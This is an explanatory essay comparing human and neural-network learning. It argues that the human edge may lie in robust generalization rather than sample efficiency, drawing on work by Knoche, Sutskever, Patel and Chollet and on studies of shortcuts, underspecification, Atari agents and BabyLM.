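# Is the human advantage over AI better generalization rather than learning from fewer examples?

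## What is the claim that people generalize better than machines?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and driverless cars all use neural networks, one family of such programs. Neural networks usually need far more examples than a person does to get good at something. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples or interactions to reach a given level of performance, and people appear to be far more sample-efficient than neural networks.

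Some researchers think that most of people's lead in learning from few examples disappears once the comparison is fair. One reply is that people's real advantage is generalization, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, rather than the number of examples they need. For example, a person who learned to drive in a small town can usually drive in a city, in a hired van or through a hailstorm without a lesson in any of them. Whether the reply is correct depends on exactly what it claims, which takes some vocabulary to define precisely.

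### How a neural network learns

Suppose a grocer wants a camera that can tell apples from pears. A neural network could do this with a long formula that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs the probability that the fruit is an apple. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, perhaps a few million for a fruit sorter and trillions for the largest language models. The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

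Training means adjusting the parameters. The grocer collects, say, ten thousand correctly labeled photographs. For each one, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. A common choice is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave the correct label. If q is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if q is 0.1 it is about 2.3, so the loss is large when the network is confident in a wrong answer. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss slightly, makes the change, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

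A low loss on those ten thousand photographs proves little, because the network may have memorized them. So the grocer holds back another thousand and tests the network on those, which is the ordinary test of generalization. But the held-back photographs come from the same shop, camera and lamps, so they belong to the training distribution, the overall pattern of which cases turn up and how often. Photographs from an open-air market in the rain would be out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from conditions that differ systematically from those of the training data. Robustness is how little performance drops when conditions change in ways that should not matter. If the sorter gets 98% right in the shop and 71% at the market, its accuracy has dropped 27 points, which is poor robustness.

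It might fall so far because the grocer always laid the apples on a green mat and the pears on a white one. The rule "green mat means apple" then fits every training photograph and every held-back one. This rule is a shortcut, one that works on the training data and ordinary tests but fails when an incidental cue changes. A rule about the fruit would fit the photographs just as well, so which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A child would probably never consider the mat, partly because the child has handled fruit before. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing the examples, and it can come from evolution, earlier experience or design.

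Networks can have rich priors too. Engineers now usually begin with pretraining, a broad first stage of training on very large amounts of text or other data. In this stage, a language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A grocer who starts with a network pretrained on web photographs might need only a few hundred pictures of fruit. This is an example of transfer, the use in one task of something learned in another. Transfer between similar tasks, such as recognizing apples and then quinces, is called near transfer, and transfer between dissimilar tasks is called far transfer.

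Two other kinds of learning often come up. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A robot arm packing fruit might earn a point for every unbruised pear, and its parameters change to make the actions that earned points more likely. With in-context learning, a language model adapts to examples in its input, and its parameters stay the same. For example, someone might give the model the names and descriptions of three unfamiliar fruits, then ask about a fourth.

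### The case that the gap is closing

Samuel Knoche makes the fullest recent argument for a small gap in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. Knoche grants that machines look much worse than people on the raw numbers. AlphaStar, a neural network that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from roughly 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then from about 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in well under a year. But Knoche disputes that these numbers measure the learning algorithm.

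Much of the argument rests on priors, meaning what a learner already knows before starting a task. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent well over a decade learning about objects, motion and other people, though how much data a childhood contains is disputed. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of that along with the task. As evidence that people slow down when they can't use their priors, Knoche cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed the cues that players rely on from a simple platform game, for instance by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks. When they masked the main object-related cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A reinforcement-learning agent, on a smaller game of the same type, did about as well without most of those cues as with them. A language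 model, which does have a rich prior, can often pick up a new notation from a single example.

Knoche next discusses learning inside a model of the world. An agent can learn to predict what its actions will lead to and practise on those predictions, so it needs less real experience. Dreamer 4, a system by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game itself. EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues (2024), had the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human reference score on 15 of them. It sometimes lost by a wide margin, as in Private Eye, where it scored about 100 points against nearly 70,000 for the human. Knoche attributes such failures mainly to missing priors about how games work. Language models have had very little training of this kind, so part of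 the gap may exist because nobody has applied the technique to them at scale.

Labs could also get more out of their data. They have had little reason to try because text has been so plentiful, but four passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over four times as much. Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a better start with 160 million tokens of abstract, computer-generated patterns than with ten times as much web text. Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents related to the ones in its training data. Adding these documents to the training data brought up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more unique text would have brought.

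Knoche thinks evolved rewards matter too, but seems less sure how much. Hunger, pain, social signals and curiosity steer what a child learns, and an artificial version of curiosity helped an AI agent, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari set. Brain size is the remaining factor. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If we crudely count each synapse as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest models, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss. The computer in a Tesla can only hold a network more than a thousand times smaller than a brain, which may be why the network is trained on so many miles of driving data.

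Knoche concludes that familiar methods can close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation on each example. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that someone will find a very different algorithm that needs much less computation.

Knoche's argument is hard to dismiss on sample efficiency, and the point about priors is enough by itself to rule out the least reasonable comparisons. It is weaker on generalization. The Atari agents are tested on the same game they trained on, so an agent could reach a superhuman score after two hours and still fail badly if somebody changed the colours. The score doesn't show whether it would, and neither do most of the other results Knoche cites.

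### The reply

Ilya Sutskever gave the reply its best-known wording. He co-authored the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped set off the deep learning boom, co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, according to the forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November 2025. Patel remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact would suggest. Sutskever also found this confusing, and described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

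Part of Sutskever's explanation is that companies choose their reinforcement-learning tasks with in mind the public tests they want to do well on. This would do little harm if models that learned those tasks also improved at related tasks. Sutskever thinks they don't, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The argument rests mostly on an analogy about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and does really well. Asked which student will have the better career, Patel picked the second. Sutskever agreed and said that today's models are like the first student, only more so. Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, as Knoche would. Sutskever could only answer that such students have "it". He didn't think pretraining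 was equal to "it", because a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

Patel asked why models need so much more data than people, and why, even leaving the amount of data aside, it is so much harder to teach a model what one wants. A senior researcher, for example, mentors a junior one by talking, showing code and explaining how to think about a problem, and the junior picks up a way of working. Nobody has to design a curriculum or an automatic grader for each step. Patel suspected that the two questions might be related. Sutskever addressed both, adding that human robustness is "staggering" and that people learn well even in mathematics and coding, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them.

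Sutskever bases this view on his experience training a great many networks, an anecdote and an analogy, rather than on measurements, and he declined to describe the machine-learning principle that might explain the difference. The essayist Gwern is more specific in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative proposal for training networks differently. Gwern holds that networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do in like-for-like comparisons, but that we still need to explain why people generalize more robustly and are largely immune to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. So it is possible to accept much of Knoche's case and still think that people have an advantage. However, Gwern mostly treats that advantage as known and looks for a theory to explain it, spending little time showing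 that it exists.

In June 2026 Patel also argued, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that it isn't clear models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years, and that they improved mainly because developers widened and improved the training data. Patel says that for each skill, companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce worked examples and grading schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. As further evidence, Patel notes that models with freely available parameters trail the best closed ones by only about four months, reasoning that rivals can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy training tricks that way. This inference seems weak, since rivals can also learn training tricks by reading papers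 and hiring one another's staff.

 That is, the inference is loose: methods leak between companies as well as data does, so quick catching-up is weak evidence for either.

A follow-up by Patel and Jerry Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested part of the claim. They trained small language models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They warn that the models were tiny, that data quality may matter less for large ones, and that many design improvements were valuable because they made bigger training runs possible. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

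The grocer can widen the data by adding ten thousand photographs from the rainy market. The sorter will then work there, but that market is now part of the training distribution. The grocer still won't know how well the sorter would work at a night market.

### Three claims that experiments can check

"People generalize better" is too loose to test as it stands. It contains at least three narrower claims, and they could come apart.

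One claim is that people stay more reliable when conditions change. We can test this by taking a person and a network that do equally well in the shop and comparing how far each one's accuracy falls at the market. A clearly larger fall for the network supports the claim, while equal falls or a larger one for the person count against it. The test only works if the change shouldn't matter to the task. If rain hides the fruit completely, for example, everyone fails and the comparison is uninformative.

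The claim about transfer needs a different experiment, one that measures how much earlier learning helps, because a high score in a new domain may only mean that pretraining covered it. For example, some learners practise on apples and pears and others don't, then all of them learn to grade cheese, and the experimenter measures how much the fruit practice helped. The claim gains support if the practice helps people more than it helps networks, especially if the two tasks have little in common. It loses support if networks benefit as much as people do, or if people barely benefit.

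Swapping the mats tests for shortcuts. A learner that calls a pear on a green mat an apple has relied on the mat. The claim predicts that networks will do this more often than people who learned from the same photographs. It would count against the claim if networks relied on the fruit, or if people relied on the mat just as often. Shortcut use and reliability overlap but are not the same. Blur can ruin a network's accuracy even when it uses no shortcut, and a network that depends on a shortcut can stay accurate for years if nobody moves the mats.

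Patel's question about teaching doesn't fit any of these tests neatly, though transfer comes closest. Patel's point about data affects what passing any of them shows. A network that copes with the market after training on every market in the country is reliable there, which is what the grocer cares about. But its success is much weaker evidence about whether its way of learning generalizes as a person's does. To judge that, a researcher needs to know what was in the training data.

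## Is generalizing well different from learning from few examples?

The reply to Knoche works only if learning quickly and generalizing well are separate abilities, and by definition they are. Suppose a learner sees n examples from a training distribution P and settles on a rule. Let E(n) be that rule's average error on new cases from P, and S(n) its average error on cases from Q, a distribution with changed conditions. Sample efficiency is how quickly E(n) falls as n grows, and robustness is how little S(n) exceeds E(n). Nothing in these definitions makes the two errors fall together, so a learner could reduce E(n) quickly while S(n) stays high.

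Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured both kinds of error on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network to name the animals at ten sites, then tested it at those sites and at nine new ones. It got 19% of the pictures wrong at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the species were much the same and mainly the scenery changed. To reach the same error rate, the network needed about 500 training examples of an animal when tested at familiar sites and about 10,000 when tested at new ones. The factor of 20 is rough, since they read it off lines that fit their data loosely. They also didn't test people, who might struggle with some of these dark, blurry pictures too.

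### Why more of the same data doesn't help

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape behind them. Suppose the training pictures show equal numbers of each animal, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" scores 95%. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass, it scores 5%. A rule based on the animal's shape gets some pictures wrong because the animal is half hidden or badly lit, but it scores 93% in both settings.

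Training favors the rule with fewer mistakes. In 100 pictures, the background rule makes about 5 mistakes and the shape rule about 7. If the two rules' mistakes are unrelated, the shape rule will by chance make fewer in a bit over a fifth of such samples. In 10,000 pictures, the counts are about 500 and 700, and the shape rule practically never makes fewer. So more photographs from this source make the learner more likely to pick the wrong rule.

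Using both cues doesn't help much either. They disagree in about 11 pictures out of 100, and in those the background is right 59% of the time. A learner that gets only a yes or no from each cue should therefore always follow the background. A real network gets more detailed evidence, so it might follow a very clear hump instead of the grass, but it would still rely on the grass whenever the hump was hard to see.

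This depends on the shape rule being slightly worse in training. If it scored 97%, more pictures would eventually favor it. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes the related objection that one dataset can be enough to rule out the background. If only 80% of cows stand on grass, grass can't be what makes something a cow. But a test this strict would also reject the shape rule, which fails on 7% of the pictures.

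Arjovsky and colleagues would instead collect pictures from several places and keep them separate. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link with grass varies while the link with shape stays the same. The standard practice of shuffling the two collections together hides this difference. Their method searches for features for which the same rule works best in every place. The idea is sensible, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues that the method will often do no better than ordinary training.

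The wildlife camera results are consistent with this. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each site, accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so the last doubling added less than half a point. They expected that many more sites would narrow the gap. Very large collections do tend to help. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports an average robustness score of 0.42 for a baseline image model and 0.74 for one trained on 7,800 times as much data. This is probably partly because a collection that large comes from many more places.

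### When the ordinary test can't choose

In the cow example, the wrong rule does better in training. Two rules can also do equally well, as the grocer's mat and fruit rules did. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from P.

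One example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Yet in the standard model, infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second.

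D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

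The spread is real but small next to the average copy's 56-point fall, so differences between seeds can't explain most of that fall. Some of it may reflect how little a badly pixelated picture shows. But changing the seed explores only a few of the rules that would score equally well on the ordinary test, and a very different procedure might find a more robust one. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, against 25.9% for ResNet-50.

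### Does faster learning bring robustness with it?

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on 14 language datasets. A model that improves on P usually improves on Q as well, so they compared models with equal accuracy on P to see whether some were still more accurate on Q. Larger pretrained models needed fewer examples at all three kinds of task, but they were noticeably more robust on average at only one, judging whether a review is positive. Even there, larger models trained on single sentences gained accuracy on sentences but not on reviews several sentences long, so by this measure they became less robust. These models were tiny by today's standards and the results may not hold now, but they show that a model can learn from fewer examples without generalizing better.

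Newer work supports the same conclusion. *VIGOR* (2026) describes additions to a reinforcement-learning agent that help it cope with unfamiliar visual distractions, while it learns from nearly as few attempts as before. In *No Free Efficiency* (2026), several methods of making training more efficient made vision and language models more vulnerable to attack, though resisting attacks is only one kind of robustness.

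### The case that they are one advantage

All of this concerns machines. In people, generalizing well and learning from few examples may both come from a good prior. Someone who knows that animals walk around and keep their shape needs only one labeled example to learn what a camel is, and will then recognize one on a beach. The same knowledge reduces the number of examples the person needs and lets them cope with the change of scene, so it seems odd to count these as two advantages.

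There is some evidence for this. In the number game, people see one or more examples of a hidden number concept and judge which other numbers fit it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and a GPT model with a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior over possible concepts and updates it on the examples. People's answers were closer to the Bayesian model's than GPT's were. Given a single number, GPT rarely extended the concept beyond it, but with four numbers it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. Built-in knowledge can also help machines extrapolate. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites systems that combine networks with explicit rules and can handle longer additions than they trained on, but it warns that the benefit depends on the rules still being valid in the new setting.

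However, a prior in favor of shape isn't always enough. Under Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies its starting odds by how much better one rule explains the data than the other. Suppose a learner starts at 10,000 to 1 in favor of the shape rule. A typical set of 100 cow and camel pictures favors the background rule by about 250 to 1, so the learner still prefers shape by about 40 to 1. A typical set of 200 favors the background rule by about 61,000 to 1, so the learner switches to that rule and becomes less robust than it was after 100.

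Something similar may happen in real networks. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that partway through fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, models pretrained on larger datasets did better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy predicted. This advantage had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning.

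A good Bayesian answer to this is to give the learner a better prior. A person who knows that cows are often on grass because they eat it won't start calling every animal in a field a cow, however many cows on grass they see. This kind of prior helps the learner both learn from few examples and generalize well, and its effect persists with more data. But it works because it captures something true in both P and Q. A prior that favored classifying pictures by their landscape would also speed up learning on the training pictures, but it would lead the learner to misclassify cows on a beach.

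Generalizing well and learning from few examples may well have a common source in people, but a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) draws a testable prediction from the view that they are a single advantage: among systems built for the same task, the more efficient ones should lose less performance when conditions change. A correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 trained variants would count against it. Liu and colleagues' results already count somewhat against a general version of this prediction, although they measured efficiency differently.

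Sutskever took people's skill at mathematics and coding as a sign that their advantage doesn't come from a complicated prior, and told Patel that people "might have just better machine learning, period." But a prior could be very general, such as an expectation that patterns have stable causes, and a prior like that is hard to separate from the learning method.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

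François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, had to draw that line in order to define intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, treats general learning strategies as part of intelligence itself, and treats knowledge about objects, numbers and so on as a prior that a fair measure has to allow for. Intelligence is then the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out an average over the different courses that training could take, the formula is:

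intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much we care about the task. The other terms depend on the shortest computer program that would pass the test. Priors are the share of that program the system already has at the start. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the relevant new information the system receives in training, so repeats of something it has already learned don't count. Generalization difficulty starts from the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. It is the amount of code needed to turn that program into one that passes the test, given what the system started with, divided by the length of the passing program. If the cow test uses more pictures from the same source, the background rule already passes and the difficulty is 0. If the test shows animals against a white wall,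 the background rule is useless, and the difficulty is close to 1 for a system that starts out knowing nothing about animals.

For example, suppose two learners start with priors of 0.2 and reach equal skill on a task of difficulty 0.8, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6. Leaving out value and skill, their scores are 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 1. On a task of difficulty 0, where the test contains nothing new, both would score 0 however few examples they needed.

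Chollet uses OpenAI Five as an example of skill without generalization. It trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, so it works better as a guide to designing tests. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. This doubt seems right, but the definition is still useful here because it separates speed, prior knowledge and novelty.

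### What a fair comparison needs

A system can learn from few or many examples and be robust or brittle, and real systems exist in all four combinations. The robot model *Flex-π* (2026) is an example of the hardest combination to find, robust behavior learned from few examples. It kept the highest success rates among the models compared when all of them had only half the real-world demonstrations. In a separate test with a large visual change, it lost 4.7 points, while the rival that had started out strongest lost 26.7.

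| | Robust | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Few examples** | *Flex-π*: ahead on half the demonstrations, and loses 4.7 points under visual change | Larger language models in Liu and colleagues: need fewer examples, but gain nothing on longer reviews |
| **Many examples** | BiT in D'Amour and colleagues: about 300 million pretraining images, and twice ResNet-50's score on ObjectNet | OpenAI Five, as Chollet describes it: 45,000 years of play, beaten within days |

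"Generalizing well" and "few examples" are both relative. BiT still does far worse on ObjectNet than on ordinary pictures, and "few" in the robot's case refers only to demonstrations of the task. A small drop in performance can also be a misleading sign of good generalization. Another model in the *Flex-π* tests did about as well after visual changes as before, but only because it had hardly ever succeeded before them.

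Comparing how much two learners' performance drops when conditions change is therefore fair only if both had the same experience beforehand. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. Two robot systems learned to stack bowls from the same 80 recorded episodes and did about equally well in familiar conditions. In changed conditions, one succeeded in 75% of its 20 trials and the other in 55%, a difference of only four trials. The better system had also learned from simulations and from recordings of people doing similar tasks, so the two had the same experience only in the last stage of training.

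Matching the prior experience of a person and a machine is much harder, since the person has lived through childhood and the machine has been trained on much of the internet. Chollet suggests building tests that need only the knowledge people are born with, and listing that knowledge explicitly. Even then, a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this has probably happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, and that hidden test tasks now need to differ systematically from the public ones.

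## How much of the human advantage is prior knowledge?

If people's lead comes mostly from what they already know, it should shrink when that knowledge no longer helps. Video games are convenient for testing this because an experimenter can change a game's graphics without changing its rules. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, in the experiment that Knoche cites. The player has to fetch a key, avoid spikes and monsters, and reach a door. A separate group of 120 people played each version of the game, and nobody knew the goal in advance.

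| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
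| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

General expectations helped players more than specific facts did. It helps to know that keys open doors. Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 people did once plain blocks replaced the objects. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike. So many players quit the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute average is probably too low, since it seems to leave out the people who gave up.

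The learning agent, which had a built-in reward for curiosity, played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for agents of the time. Hiding most of the cues had little effect on the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, which acts as a built-in prior about similarity.

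On the small game people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If hiding every cue slowed people down elevenfold there, as it did on the big game, they would need about 33,000 actions, still about 120 times fewer than the agent. By this rough estimate, visual cues explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. The rest could also come from prior knowledge rather than better learning, because even in the hardest version people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the player left.

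Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge in

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA. It starts out assuming that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that events happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It has to discover the rest of the rules by playing. EMPA scores each possible rulebook θ with Bayes' rule:

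p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ, EMPA's actions) × p(θ)

EMPA gives every rulebook the same starting probability p(θ), so its prior knowledge lies in which rulebooks it allows. It still allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ rulebooks for a game with ten kinds of object. EMPA plans by simulating the game under the most likely rulebook, and it explores by bringing together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch.

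Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Everything appeared as colored blocks, so the people couldn't recognize a key or a monster either. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won times the number of levels won per step. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps gets 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps gets 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

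EMPA came within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than them on about two thirds. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent without this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. It also generalized worse. In a game about catching butterflies, it learned the first four levels but failed the fifth for the rest of its million steps because the obstacles had a slightly different shape. People and EMPA had no trouble with that level. Here a single prior made learning both faster and more robust, as we would expect if the two advantages come from the same source.

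But EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, while people had to work these out from a screen. The games were also written in the same description language as EMPA's rulebooks, so the correct rulebook was nearly always among the ones it considered. Knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because EMPA failed at many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its directed exploration with random moves. The experiment shows that a suitable prior, combined with good planning, can account for human speed on simple games, but it doesn't show where people get their prior.

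### Two hours of Atari

Most research on fast learning gives the agent much less to start with. The usual test is Atari 100k, the set of 26 games that EfficientZero V2 learned from two hours' play each, or 100,000 actions. According to Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, these are games that don't need advanced exploration or memory, so the selection already favors the machines. To compare games, researchers convert each score to a common scale:

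(agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (human score − random player's score)

A score of 1 on this scale means human level. The human scores are fixed figures from professional players, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286. The mean is much higher because the agent scored very high on a few games, including about 14 on Breakout and 12 on Demon Attack. In the submarine game Seaquest, it scored 1,974 points against the human 42,055, or under 0.05 on the common scale. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, it scored zero.

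Knoche counts nine games on which the human score beats every learning agent that Wang and colleagues listed. Most of them involve mazes, long waits or rewards that are far apart, whereas the games that agents win easily tend to be fast and give points often. In Freeway, for example, the only reward comes from getting all the way across the road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) gives this as the reason that a new agent pressing buttons at random almost never earns a reward. A person who sees a figure beside a road will probably try to cross it before scoring any points.

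Later agents haven't clearly changed this. *DyMoDreamer* (September 2025) had a mean of 1.566 and a median of 0.713, and *NASDAQ* (2026) had a mean of 0.93 and a median of 0.34. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues improved an older agent, BBF, by averaging the estimates of five networks. This raised the mean over the middle half of its results from 0.84 to 0.96, though that measure isn't directly comparable with the other figures. A single network about as large as the five combined scored only 0.72.

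Machines that start with almost no knowledge can now learn some games as fast as people. They are furthest behind people where it helps to already know what is worth trying, as we would expect if much of the gap comes from prior knowledge.

### How much data is in a childhood?

If people get that knowledge from experience, a childhood has to contain enough experience to supply it. A childhood doesn't contain much text. A 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's language model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). That is over 100,000 times as much.

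The senses might make up the difference. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 57 times as much data as a large text collection. Knoche thinks LeCun assumed far too much data per nerve fiber, and recalculates for a 12-year-old:

1 million fibers × 10 bits per second × 1.2 for the second eye × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A collection of 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child still receives about 15 times as many bits. But Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that everything a person senses before adulthood amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at most a few percent of such a collection.

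The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred, partly because it isn't clear what should count as data. By Knoche's method, an hour in a familiar bedroom counts as about 11 billion tokens of text, though the child may learn almost nothing new there. Knoche warns that the calculation doesn't account for this kind of repetition.

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment on Knoche's post that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are basically as smart as everyone else. Patel makes the same objection, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that blind and deaf people do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. This would be very hard to explain if people became intelligent by taking in large amounts of visual data.

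The strength of the objection depends on how much data the other senses deliver. Byrnes thinks over 99% of sensory data is visual. Combined with Knoche's total for the eyes, that would mean a blind child receives less than a sixth as much data as the text collection holds. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together might deliver about as much as the eyes, which would give a blind child much more data than the text collection. Both estimates are very rough. But the amount of data probably isn't what matters, since a blind child can learn by touch that objects are solid and stay where one puts them. Experience could therefore still be a source of the prior, but comparing data volumes becomes much less interesting.

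The objection to evolution as the other possible source of prior knowledge is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses would take about 19,000 gigabytes. Patel concludes that evolution can't have supplied anything like a trained network, and more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning.

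This seems right about stored details, but a useful prior can be tiny. "Things that look alike behave alike" takes one line to state, and it was one of the most valuable expectations in the platform game. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate content, such as a concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as what the brain tries to predict. The genome has plenty of room for machinery and for a modest amount of content.

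### Networks raised on a child's data

A more direct approach is to train a network on roughly what a child gets. BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three rounds and some related experiments. The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults scored about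 90%. Children reach roughly adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

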